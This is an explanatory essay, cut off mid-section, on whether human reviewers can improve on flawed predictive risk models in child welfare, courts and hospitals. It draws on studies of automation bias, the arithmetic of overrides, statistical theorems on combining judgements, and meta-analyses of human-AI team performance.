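# Whether Human Review Can Rescue a Flawed Algorithmic Model

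## What would it mean for a person to rescue a flawed model?

Public agencies, courts, hospitals and companies use predictive models to help make decisions about individual people. These models are statistical formulas that turn recorded facts about a case, such as earlier arrests or hospital visits, into a score, which can be a number, label or recommendation. When the stakes are high, an official, doctor or manager usually sees the score before it takes effect and can accept, change or reject it. This is called human review, or keeping a "human in the loop". All such models make mistakes, and some make many. Agencies and their critics disagree about whether human review makes a poor model acceptable.

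A worker on a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania might get a call from a school nurse who says that two young brothers come to class hungry and that their mother smelled of alcohol at the gate. The worker opens the family's file and finds three earlier reports and a recent arrest. She then generates a risk score, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 20.

The family is invented, but the set-up follows the one that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes in Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh. A score of 4 puts the predicted risk in the fourth-lowest of twenty equal bands. The model's target is the recorded outcome that developers train it to predict, which here is chiefly a child's removal from home within two years. A threshold ties a consequence to part of the scale. When the removal score reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval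 to close the call without an investigation. A 4 triggers nothing, and the law doesn't decide the matter either, since staff have discretion over reports of neglect, truancy and parental substance use, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). If the worker sends an investigator anyway, she overrides the score, meaning that she departs from its recommendation.

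She may have good reason to. The nurse's account is outside information, something the reviewer knows and the model did not use. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in real cases, based on transcripts of child-welfare team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. In a discussion of a child hurt in an altercation with their mother, one worker guessed that without the family's long record the score "would be a 1", because the Colorado model did not consider the injury in the current report.

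An override can correct a score only if the score was wrong, and a single outcome can't show that it was. In the Colorado model, a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and a child with the top score of 20 had a 35% chance. Most children with the top score therefore stayed at home, and a few with low scores were removed, so one removal after a score of 4 doesn't show that the model was wrong. A score counts as wrong here when it misstates the risk supported by the facts available at the time, either because an input was false or because the model left out something important. Overriding such a score is a corrective override. Any other override changes the result without correcting an error, and it may do harm.

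### The two opposing claims

Defenders of imperfect models say that errors are tolerable because a trained person makes the final decision. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) states that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions", whatever the score. As evidence, the department reported that in the tool's first full year, staff investigated only 63% of the referrals flagged as "mandatory" and about 30% of those with the lowest scores. The strongest form of the argument compares workers who have a score with workers who don't. Hotline staff have hundreds of pieces of administrative data for each call and little hope of weighing them all consistently. The tool does some of that weighing, and the worker, who has heard the caller, can reject scores that make no sense.

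Critics reply that review leaves the model's flaws in place and adds human error. To improve the results, a reviewer has to tell wrong scores from right ones, usually in a field where the agency bought a model because people predict badly. If she can't, she will let errors through and override correct scores. Green (2022) concludes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that an agency that trusts a model only with many overrides should improve the model or stop using it.

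The Allegheny figures show that staff felt free to depart from the score, and a reviewer who never departs from it cannot rescue anything. But a supervisor who overrode scores by tossing a coin would also produce a high override rate. Evidence that overrides fall mostly on scores that were wrong would support the defenders. The critics are right that review leaves the model itself unchanged, but that doesn't matter if the final decisions improve.

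### Kinds of flaw

A model can be flawed in very different ways, and a person who reviews one file at a time can see some flaws more easily than others. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) catalogue some of these flaws in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They study cases where an institution uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 candidate systems and examined eight closely, including the Allegheny tool and COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

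Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to each system: good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the prediction target may not match what the institution cares about, the training data may not resemble the place of use, social outcomes are hard to predict accurately, performance differs between groups, people cannot effectively contest the result, and people adapt their behaviour to the measure. For each of the 56 pairings of system and objection, they report either concrete or partial evidence, though "partial" sometimes means that the evidence comes from a closely related system. They conclude that design or engineering changes cannot easily fix these flaws, and that developers should have to justify such systems before anyone deploys them. To consider what a person reading the score can do about the flaws, which is a separate question, it helps to regroup their material into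 six kinds of flaw.

The simplest flaw is a wrong input in a single case, where the formula works as its designers intended but uses a false fact. Wang and colleagues note that incorrect criminal-history records have produced incorrect COMPAS scores, and that defendants had no way to change the data. The same problem can occur on a large scale. They write that a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, in many cases based on incorrect data.

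Even when every input is right, a model's scores contain random error. Administrative records leave out most of what will shape a person's next two years, so scores scatter around the true risk in no particular direction. When models predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, their predictions for individuals are so uncertain that people with the same true risk can land in very different risk groups. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic, a large American health-technology company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of the limits to prediction,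 though a gap that wide could have other causes too.

A miscalibrated model gets the level of risk wrong. When a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, was developed using 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool might still rank local defendants in the right order, but with a threshold that made sense for the training data, it labels far too many of them dangerous, which leads to over-detention.

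That example results from a shift between the training data and the place of use. Such a shift should be listed separately because it can also make the ranking wrong, if facts that indicate risk in one place indicate something else in another. The conditions for a shift arise easily. For example, developers built and validated the Ohio Risk Assessment System on a small sample of defendants in Ohio, and its use then spread across the country.

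Worse performance for one group is harder to define, because it depends on which errors one counts. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders could answer that a given score meant much the same thing for both groups. These statements can both be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low-risk. In group A, the model labels 50 people high-risk, of whom 20 do not reoffend. Neither do 40 of the people it labels low-risk, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 60 people who do not reoffend, or 33%. In group B, it labels only 20 people high-risk, of whom 8 do not reoffend. Neither do 64 of the people it labels low-risk, so it wrongly flags 8 of 72, or 11%. The labels mean the same in both groups, yet people who do not reoffend are three times as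 likely to be labelled high-risk in group A. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no adjustment to an imperfect model removes every such gap.

Target mismatch, finally, is a gap between what a model predicts and what the decision-maker cares about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime if released. No database records that, so developers train models on rearrest. But police do not catch everyone, and where they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they make more arrests there for the same conduct. A model could therefore predict rearrest perfectly and still misjudge who will commit a crime, just as a health-care model that predicts spending can misjudge who is ill.

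Two of the seven objections do not fit well in this list. One concerns a wrong response to a correct prediction. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring is wasted if the student is leaving because of a planned move to another city. The other, strategic behaviour, mostly results in false inputs. For example, COMPAS uses a questionnaire that asks defendants whether "a hungry person has a right to steal", and they can easily guess the safer answer.

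### How reviewers misuse a score

Automation bias means following a score even though available information shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the score did not flag it. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the first an error of commission. A driver makes this error by following the satnav into a closed road, past a sign saying it is closed. An error of omission is a failure to act because no alarm sounded. Their example is pilots in highly automated cockpits who rely on the automatic cues and stop looking for trouble themselves. The hotline worker would make an error of omission if she saw the 4 and closed the call without opening the file.

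Algorithm aversion is rejecting a model's advice after seeing the model err, even when the model is more accurate than one's own judgement. An example is someone who deletes a weather app after it fails to predict rain once and goes back to judging by the sky, though he has been wrong more often that way.

A worker can follow a wrong score without showing automation bias if nothing available hints at the error, and she can reject a score without showing algorithm aversion if the nurse told her something new. De-Arteaga and colleagues also observe that researchers have mostly studied the two tendencies in different kinds of work. The evidence on automation bias comes largely from cockpits, control systems and medical diagnosis, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it, while the evidence on aversion comes largely from forecasts of sales, grades or rearrest, where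 every predictor makes some errors and users see them. Time pressure and complex tasks also increase over-reliance, and having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Findings about radiologists therefore may not apply to judges.

### Three benchmarks

Whether a person has rescued a flawed model depends on what the result is compared with, and people who argue about rescue often use different comparisons. In an invented example, hotline staff working without a score decide 200 of 1,000 calls wrongly. The model would decide 150 wrongly if its score settled every call. Staff who see the score decide 170 wrongly, because they fix 20 of the model's errors but get wrong 40 calls that it had right. A repaired model, retrained on better data, would decide 120 wrongly.

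A county director, a critic and a taxpayer could judge the same result differently without any of them getting the facts wrong. The director will compare the pair's 170 errors with the 200 made by the person alone and report a success. Researchers would call this augmentation, because the person does better with the model than without it. The critic will compare 170 with the model's 150 and say that review made things worse. The pair has not achieved synergy, which would require it to beat both the person alone and the model alone. The taxpayer might ask why the county accepts 170 errors when it could have had 120.

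The strongest recent evidence for risk scores in child protection compares workers with a score to workers without one. *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment with 4,681 reported families, which randomised whether a team of workers could consult a score for each family. Children fared better when the team had one. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received the score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These randomised trials are strong evidence against the view that scores only mislead the people who use them. But comparing staff with and without a score cannot show whether the staff improved on the model's predictions. De-Arteaga and colleagues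 cite earlier studies in which people did better with a model's predictions than without them, but still worse than the predictions alone.

At a minimum, a reviewer who rescues a flawed model must reach better final decisions than the score alone would have produced. Learning from the score is not enough. A harder test is whether her decisions are better than those a repaired model would produce, and repairing the model is sometimes practical. The first version of the Allegheny tool had a second target, which was whether someone would report a family again after staff had closed a call. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), this target had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect, the outcome of main concern. The county dropped it from the second version, which removed a flaw that reviewers would otherwise have had to spot in each call.

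All three comparisons need a way to count wrong decisions, and the most convenient is usually the model's own target. This favours the model when the target itself is flawed. A judge who releases a defendant because she discounts arrests for trivial offences will look mistaken in data that record only rearrest, even if she was right that the defendant posed little danger.

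## When can a reader improve on a model's output in principle?

When a score leads to a yes-or-no recommendation, such as whether to investigate a family, each override either corrects a wrong recommendation or reverses a right one. The gain from review, compared with following the model every time, is the number of wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides minus the number of right ones. In the invented hotline example above, the gain was 20 minus 40, or minus 20.

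Suppose a reviewer makes k overrides and a share p of them correct errors. She fixes pk errors and spoils (1 − p)k right answers, so her net gain is (2p − 1)k, which is positive only when p is above one half. With p fixed, making more overrides increases the size of the gain or loss but doesn't change its sign.

This count assumes that every case has a right answer, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that there are only two options. With five options, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged, so she can reduce the total number of errors even if fewer than half of her overrides are correct.

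### A worked example

Suppose a model is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides 200 of its recommendations. If she picks them at random, she corrects about 60 errors and introduces about 140, because 30% of the recommendations are wrong. Accuracy falls from 70% to about 62%. If 65% of her overrides correct errors, she corrects 130 and introduces 70, and accuracy rises to 76%. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker model.

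| Model alone is right in | Share of 200 overrides that are corrective | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 30% (random) | 60 | 140 | 620 |
| 700 | 65% | 130 | 70 | 760 |
| 550 | 45% (random) | 90 | 110 | 530 |
| 550 | 65% | 130 | 70 | 610 |

With the weaker model, random overrides do little damage, and the reviewer needs only slightly better judgement than chance to keep accuracy from falling. But the same person would probably not have a 65% success rate with both models, since an override is more likely to correct an error when there are more of them. It is more realistic to assume that she overrides the same share of wrong recommendations, and the same share of right ones, whichever model she reviews. In the second row of the table, she overrode 130 of the 300 wrong recommendations (43%) and 70 of the 700 right ones (10%). At those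 rates, she would fix 195 of the weaker model's errors and spoil 55 of its right answers, raising the number of right answers from 550 to 690. With a model that is right in 950 cases, she would fix about 22 errors and spoil 95 right answers, lowering the number to 877.

A worse model is easier to improve on, so a reviewer who helps with one model can do harm with a better one. To break even, the rate at which she overrides wrong recommendations, divided by the rate at which she overrides right ones, must be at least the ratio of right recommendations to wrong ones. That ratio is 2.3 for the model that is right in 700 cases and 19 for the one that is right in 950.

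An agency may be worse off with a bad model than with no model, even if a reviewer improves on the model's output. Suppose the reviewer would have been right in 720 cases without seeing a score. With the weaker model's score, she is right in 690, which is 140 more than the model's 550 but 30 fewer than she would have got right alone.

### Unequal costs

Errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose that leaving a child in danger is five times as bad as investigating a family needlessly, and let p be the share of overrides that correct a wrong recommendation. Overriding a "no" prevents five units of harm if the recommendation was wrong and adds one if it was right, so these overrides are worthwhile when 5p > 1 − p, or when more than one in six is corrective. Overriding a "yes" prevents one unit or adds five, so more than five in six must be corrective. In general, the break-even share is the harm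 from the error that the override might cause, divided by the combined harm of the two errors.

A worker who sends investigators to families with low scores can therefore be wrong most of the time and still do more good than harm. But she can't pick those families at random. An agency that weighed the same harms when it set its threshold will already recommend an investigation whenever the estimated risk is above one in six. If the model is well calibrated, fewer than one in six of the remaining families are in danger, so the worker has to pick a group in which the share is higher than one in six.

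Treating some mistakes as worse than others can also reverse a comparison between people and a formula. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The doctors admitted 86% of them, though only about 42% needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or were sent home and readmitted within 30 days. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted only patients with more than 7 points on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard checklist of nine facts such as pulse and haemoglobin, was right 79% of the time.

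But the rule caught only 73% of the patients with a bad outcome, while the doctors caught 99%. For every 1,000 patients, the doctors would needlessly admit roughly 350 more than the rule and miss about 110 fewer. The doctors' decisions are better if missing a patient is more than about three times as bad as admitting one needlessly, and most doctors would accept that it is. A lower threshold on the same score could have served them better, since admitting everyone with more than 1 point caught 98% of the bad outcomes with fewer needless admissions than the doctors made.

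### What an ideal reader could do with a bad score

The arithmetic shows how good overrides must be but not whether anyone could make them that good. A result in mathematical statistics sets an upper limit on how good they can be. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) compared different ways of observing something uncertain, such as two medical tests for one disease. He called one test more informative than another if someone with its result can do at least as well as someone with the other's, whatever actions are available and however serious each mistake is. He proved that this holds whenever adding random noise to the better test's results could imitate the poorer test. He also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, and he generalised the result in 1953.

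A reviewer with outside information and a score can always ignore the score and decide as they would with only the outside information. A free score therefore can't lower the best result an ideal reasoner could reach, however bad the score is.

A reader who knows how a model is wrong can often do better than ignore its output. Suppose a programming error reverses a 20-point risk scale, so that the safest families get 20 and the most dangerous get 1. Anyone who knows about the error can recover the correct scores by subtracting each score from 21. Similarly, suppose a yes-or-no model is right in only 200 of 1,000 cases and errs equally often on both kinds of case. If the reader knows this, the model is more useful to her than one that is right in 550, because she can reverse every recommendation and be right in 800. A court official could also correct the Public Safety Assessment's inflated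 risk levels if she knew how rare violent reoffending was in her own district.

Random error is different because a reader can't recover the information it destroys. Suppose the slip replaces the score with a random number for one family in three and leaves no mark on the file. A reader who knows this can trust every score a little less, but she can't tell which ones to discard.

If a reader knows nothing about a case except its score, her decision can depend only on that score, however wisely she interprets it, and a programmer could write the same policy into the software. Interpreting the score adds no new facts about the case. An agency that knows about a systematic flaw can therefore correct it once for all cases instead of relying on every reader to adjust for it. If a reader makes better decisions than the corrected score would produce, she must be using other information, such as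 a nurse's account or a detail in the file that the formula lost when it reduced the record to one number.

Blackwell's definition also gives a strict way to compare models. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares several image-recognition models with human decisions. One model was more informative than the others for every balance of losses tested, but the human decisions still added information to every model, including the best one. Most pairs of information sources cannot be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions.

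An ideal reader knows how often each score goes with each outcome and how much the score repeats what she already knows. She combines the score with her own knowledge without mistakes, and paying attention takes her no effort. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when she fails to notice the repetition, a mistake called correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Suppose a worker thinks that 10% of families like this one are in danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. The family's record triples the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. She then sees a score that a model calculated from the same record. If she treats the score as new evidence and triples the odds again, she arrives at 50%, although she has learned nothing new from it.

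In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, the benefit of a score is the value of what it adds to the reader's knowledge minus the harm from misusing it. When the score overlaps little with what the reader already knows, she gains from seeing it even if she double-counts the shared information. With moderate overlap, a weak model makes her decisions worse and a strong one improves them. With high overlap, showing her the score is never best. She should decide alone if the model is weak, and the model should decide alone if it is strong. These results depend on the assumption that people keep making the same mistake as models improve, and Amin and colleagues stress that the results would change if people learned to use the scores.

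### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of a justified override. A formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but someone who has just heard that he broke his leg should disregard it. Broken legs are too rare for the formula's data to show their effect, but a broken leg is easy to check and clearly makes the trip unlikely. The nurse's report that a mother smelled of alcohol is also outside information, but it is a much less certain guide to what will happen to her children.

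*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) warns that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, or "broken legs", and overturn more of its correct conclusions than its incorrect ones. This can easily happen because almost every file contains something unusual. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are true broken legs and that a reviewer catches them all. She also overrides the formula in 50 other cases because of details that seem just as striking but have no bearing on the outcome. If the formula is right in 70% of those 50, she fixes 15 errors and introduces 35. In total she fixes 25 errors and introduces 35, which leaves 10 more errors than the formula would have made alone.

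In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turn the broken-leg case into a formal condition that a person must sometimes detect a problem the model misses and sometimes dismiss one it wrongly flags. This condition guarantees only that there are errors to correct. To describe what happens to those errors, Campagner et al. record whether the person's own judgement, the model's output and the final decision were each right in every case.

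If the final decision always follows the reviewer and the model when they agree, only their disagreements affect whether review improves accuracy. To do better than the model alone, the reviewer must correct its errors more often than she overrides its correct answers. To do better than she would alone, she must drop her own wrong answers for the model's correct ones more often than she does the reverse. Synergy, which means doing better than either alone, requires both. A reviewer who rarely changes her mind may do no better than she would alone, and one who usually defers may do no better than the model.

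The room for improvement also depends on how often the model and the reader make the same errors. Suppose the model is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and the reader, working alone, is wrong in 350. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 105 cases, and someone who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would make 895 right decisions. If both are wrong in 250 cases, that person would make only 750. An agency can't tell which situation it is in from the two accuracy figures alone.

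*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when the correlation between two parties' errors passes a certain level, no rule that combines their answers according to each party's confidence can beat the better party. The proof does not apply to discussions that produce new answers. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally meet the necessary conditions for complementarity on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) also found little room for people to improve on a model, since the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items.

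### Why no fixed rule is safe

An agency cannot always avoid these problems by averaging the worker's estimate with the model's or by following whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They study fixed rules that turn each party's calibrated probability into a yes or a no, and call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like. The only rules that meet even this very low bar always follow the same party, with an exception for cases where another party is completely certain.

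An invented example based on their proof shows how two well-calibrated parties can go wrong together. A ward has 17 patients, of whom 14 are ill. The model gives 15 patients an 80% chance of illness, and 12 of them are ill. It is correctly certain that the other two are ill. The doctor gives five patients a 40% chance, and two of them are ill. She is correctly certain that the other 12 are ill. The three healthy patients are the only ones both are unsure about.

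For those three patients, the model gives an 80% chance of illness and the doctor gives 40%, or a 60% chance of health. The model is more confident, so following the more confident party gives the wrong answer all three times. Averaging gives a 60% chance of illness, which leads to the same three errors. The model alone would also have made three errors, while the doctor alone would have made two, by judging both of the ill patients in her uncertain group to be healthy.

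If we add a second ward in which the doctor and the model swap roles, each makes five errors alone across the two wards, and either policy for combining them makes six. Combining them is therefore worse than using either one alone, even though both are calibrated throughout.

Someone who had kept a record of both sets of predictions would have made no errors, because the patient is healthy whenever neither party is certain. Calibration measures how often each party is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other disagrees. A reviewer needs to know the second rate before she overrides the model.

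The theorem shows that no fixed rule that uses only the two probabilities can guarantee a good result. It doesn't show that people and models usually do badly together. Peng and colleagues describe two conditions under which combinations succeed. If the parties' errors are independent, a majority vote of several can beat any one of them. If someone has data on both parties' predictions and the true outcomes, a system can learn when to trust each. A hotline worker who reads the same file as the model is unlikely to make errors independent of the model's, and she will learn when to trust herself only if somebody tells her how her overrides turned out.

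The result is also limited to deterministic rules for yes-or-no decisions that count every error equally. Peng and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for other error penalties or for more than two options. When the goal is an accurate probability and the penalty is squared error, the average of the two estimates is never worse than the poorer one. Campagner and colleagues add that a person can use details of the case that a rule based on two numbers leaves out.

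The exception for certainty allows Meehl's kind of override, in which one party makes all the ordinary decisions and the other steps in only for obvious mistakes. But the guarantee holds only if the second party is never wrong when certain. Even 95% confidence isn't enough, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person who too often mistakes ordinary cases for exceptions.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

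A worker can improve on a corrected score only if she has information that the score lacks, and researchers can test for this without knowing what the information is. Alur, Laine and colleagues look for pairs of patients who are identical on every fact that the model uses. If doctors have no other information, which patient of a pair they admit is a matter of chance, and swapping the two decisions should help as often as it hurts. The researchers make these swaps at random in many copies of the data and count how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones. If this almost never happens, the doctors must have known something beyond the facts that the model uses.

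The researchers applied the test to the patients with gut bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score does not record, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, but a doctor can ask. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, the doctors had made different decisions and the patients had different outcomes. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the right patient. Chance would produce a split like that less than once in a thousand tries. So the doctors had information that no formula based on those nine facts could use, even though a simple rule based on the score was right far more often than they were.

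This finding supports the defenders of human review on one point, that a person who is less accurate than a model may still have something to add. It doesn't show that the doctors would have improved on the score if free to override it. Alur and colleagues say the test checks a necessary condition for people and models to do better together. The result also applies only to those nine facts, and a new model that recorded blood thinners might capture much of what the doctors knew. The method assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome, which is doubtful in many services, and it works poorly when a model has so many inputs that no two cases are alike. It also treats the recorded outcome as the truth, so it cannot reveal a target mismatch that the expert shares.

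Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extend the idea from identical cases to cases that no model of a chosen type can tell apart. Within each group of such cases, they fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's opinion. They prove that the formula's squared error is lower than any such model's by at least four times the squared covariance between opinion and outcome, apart from a small approximation error. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.

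For example, suppose that half of the patients in a group have a collapsed lung and no model can distinguish them from the rest. The best a model can do is predict a 50% chance for everyone, for a squared error of 0.25. If a radiologist correctly classifies 70% of the ill and 70% of the healthy, the covariance between her opinions and the outcome is 0.1, and using her opinions lowers the error to 0.21. If her opinions are unrelated to the outcome, the formula gives them no weight. When the researchers tried the method on chest X-rays, they found that human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and that they could identify this group in advance.

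That guarantee applies to a system that uses a formula to weight the expert's opinion. In ordinary human review, the expert chooses how much to rely on the formula, and she can override it even in groups where her opinion is worthless.

Extra information is also useless if it never changes a decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) makes this objection to the kind of test that Alur and colleagues propose. Suppose a hospital treats patients only when the chance of disease is above five in six, because needless treatment is five times as bad as a missed case. If a radiologist's opinion raises the estimate from 30% to 70%, the prediction may be much better, but the hospital would not treat the patient either way.

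Shah and colleagues measured the effect with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists, each of whom judged five conditions on 500 images. For each radiologist, they treated the majority opinion of the other four as the truth. Adding a radiologist's opinion improved the model's predictions considerably on average. But in the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the opinion had no estimated value for the decision 11% of the time when both errors were equally bad, and 97% of the time with the five-in-six threshold. A hospital using that threshold would waste nearly all of its radiologists' time by sending them to these cases. The estimates assume that someone combines the opinion and the score correctly, so they show the most that review could achieve.

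## Do people and models together beat the better of the two?

Experts can know things that a model leaves out, as the doctors treating gut bleeding did, and still use that knowledge poorly once they see the model's answer. Since 2020, researchers have run enough experiments on people working with AI to show the usual result.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to human review.

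The experiments produced 370 comparisons across many measures. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0 means no difference, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so there was augmentation. If individual results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), so there was no synergy. The invented hotline example shows the same pattern.

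Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour experiments in which AI helps people, which would inflate the 0.64, but no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any single hotline or hospital. About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as a worker does when she accepts or rejects a recommendation. The synergy figure for these tasks was slightly worse, at −0.27. For open-ended tasks such as writing, it was +0.19, a gain that could be due to chance.

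### Who is better at the task

The average of −0.23 combines two opposite results. In experiments where people alone beat the AI, the pairs did better on average than either did alone (g = 0.46). In experiments where the AI alone beat people, the pairs did worse on average than the AI (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Participants did one of several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%. When naming birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%.

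Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Someone who knows a bird can see that the model has named it wrongly. But a person who spots fake reviews at little better than chance can't check the model this way, so she will often override it when it is right.

This is a hypothesis, and the details of the experiment complicate it. Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 online workers and gave each of them 30 items. They fixed the AI's answers in advance so that it was right on 22 of the 30, though they told participants it was 90% accurate. It got one of 20 ordinary items wrong, but seven of ten items from two troublesome subgroups. For birds, these were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and a third group saw the answers along with a warning on each troublesome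 item giving the AI's accuracy on items of that kind.

The pair's scores of 69% and 90% are from participants who got warnings. They scored about 14 points higher than unaided people on reviews and 8 points higher on birds. At naming birds, people beat both the AI and unaided people only when they got the warnings. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on the woodpeckers than participants who had no AI. People with the same background could tell the two woodpeckers apart, but many followed the AI's answer when it gave one. They didn't reliably know when to distrust the model, even though they were better than it at the task.

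Warnings can also fail, as they did with the hotel reviews. The warnings stated that the AI was right on only 40% of reviews shorter than 50 words and 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review is either real or fake, a participant who reversed the AI's answer on every flagged review and followed it on the rest would have been right on 26 of the 30, or 87%. The participants were right on 69%, and they did no better on the flagged reviews than people without warnings. Their improvement came from following the AI more often on the other 20. Cabrera and colleagues think that people did not know what to do with the warning. A programmer with the same information could have repaired the flaw by reversing the AI's answers for the two kinds of review.

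In the third task, which used satellite images, people alone were right about 90% of the time and the AI 73%. Reviewers noticed the AI's systematic errors without any warning, so their final answers were far more accurate than the AI's. But seeing the AI's answers didn't make people significantly more accurate than they were alone, so a manager could have got much the same results without the AI.

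The split by skill may also arise simply because a weaker model leaves more errors to fix. The tasks also differed in how a mistaken override affected accuracy. The bird task offered ten species, so a participant could replace one wrong answer with another without lowering accuracy, while every mistaken override of a hotel review turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### The same pattern with generative AI

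Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35.

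These 171 comparisons come from 54 experiments, about one in eight of the total. Most researchers who study people working with generative AI never check whether the AI would have done better alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the figure shrank to −0.20, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this analysis, from finding papers to copying out the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI agent from another company checked further samples. The agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. The researchers call their own checks small and want larger, independent ones. They also excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so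 the update contains no direct test of risk scores, which is a more serious limit for child welfare or bail.

The two analyses differ on what helps. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did about equally well whether or not the AI explained its answers. Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task made no significant difference either, though only four comparisons tested a division that the experimenters had set in advance. In the 2026 data, both explanations and divided tasks went with larger gains over people alone, but only divided tasks also went with better results relative to the better of the person or the AI alone. Explanations would produce this pattern if they only persuaded people to follow a good model more often, without helping anyone find an error.

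Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for future experiments, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in many other ways. In ordinary review, a hotline worker checks a finished score that already covers the whole case. If the finding on division of labour holds up, it favours splitting the case instead, for example by having the model summarise the family's record while the worker assesses what the caller said.

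The update also gives less support to the more hopeful half of the 2024 result, which was that pairs clearly beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI. In the newer experiments, pairs outperformed people by a wide margin when the AI was better, but not when people were.

### Which errors people correct

Overall accuracy can rise even when reviewers catch fewer of a model's mistakes. Two 2026 studies examined this on individual questions, using language models on varied tasks.

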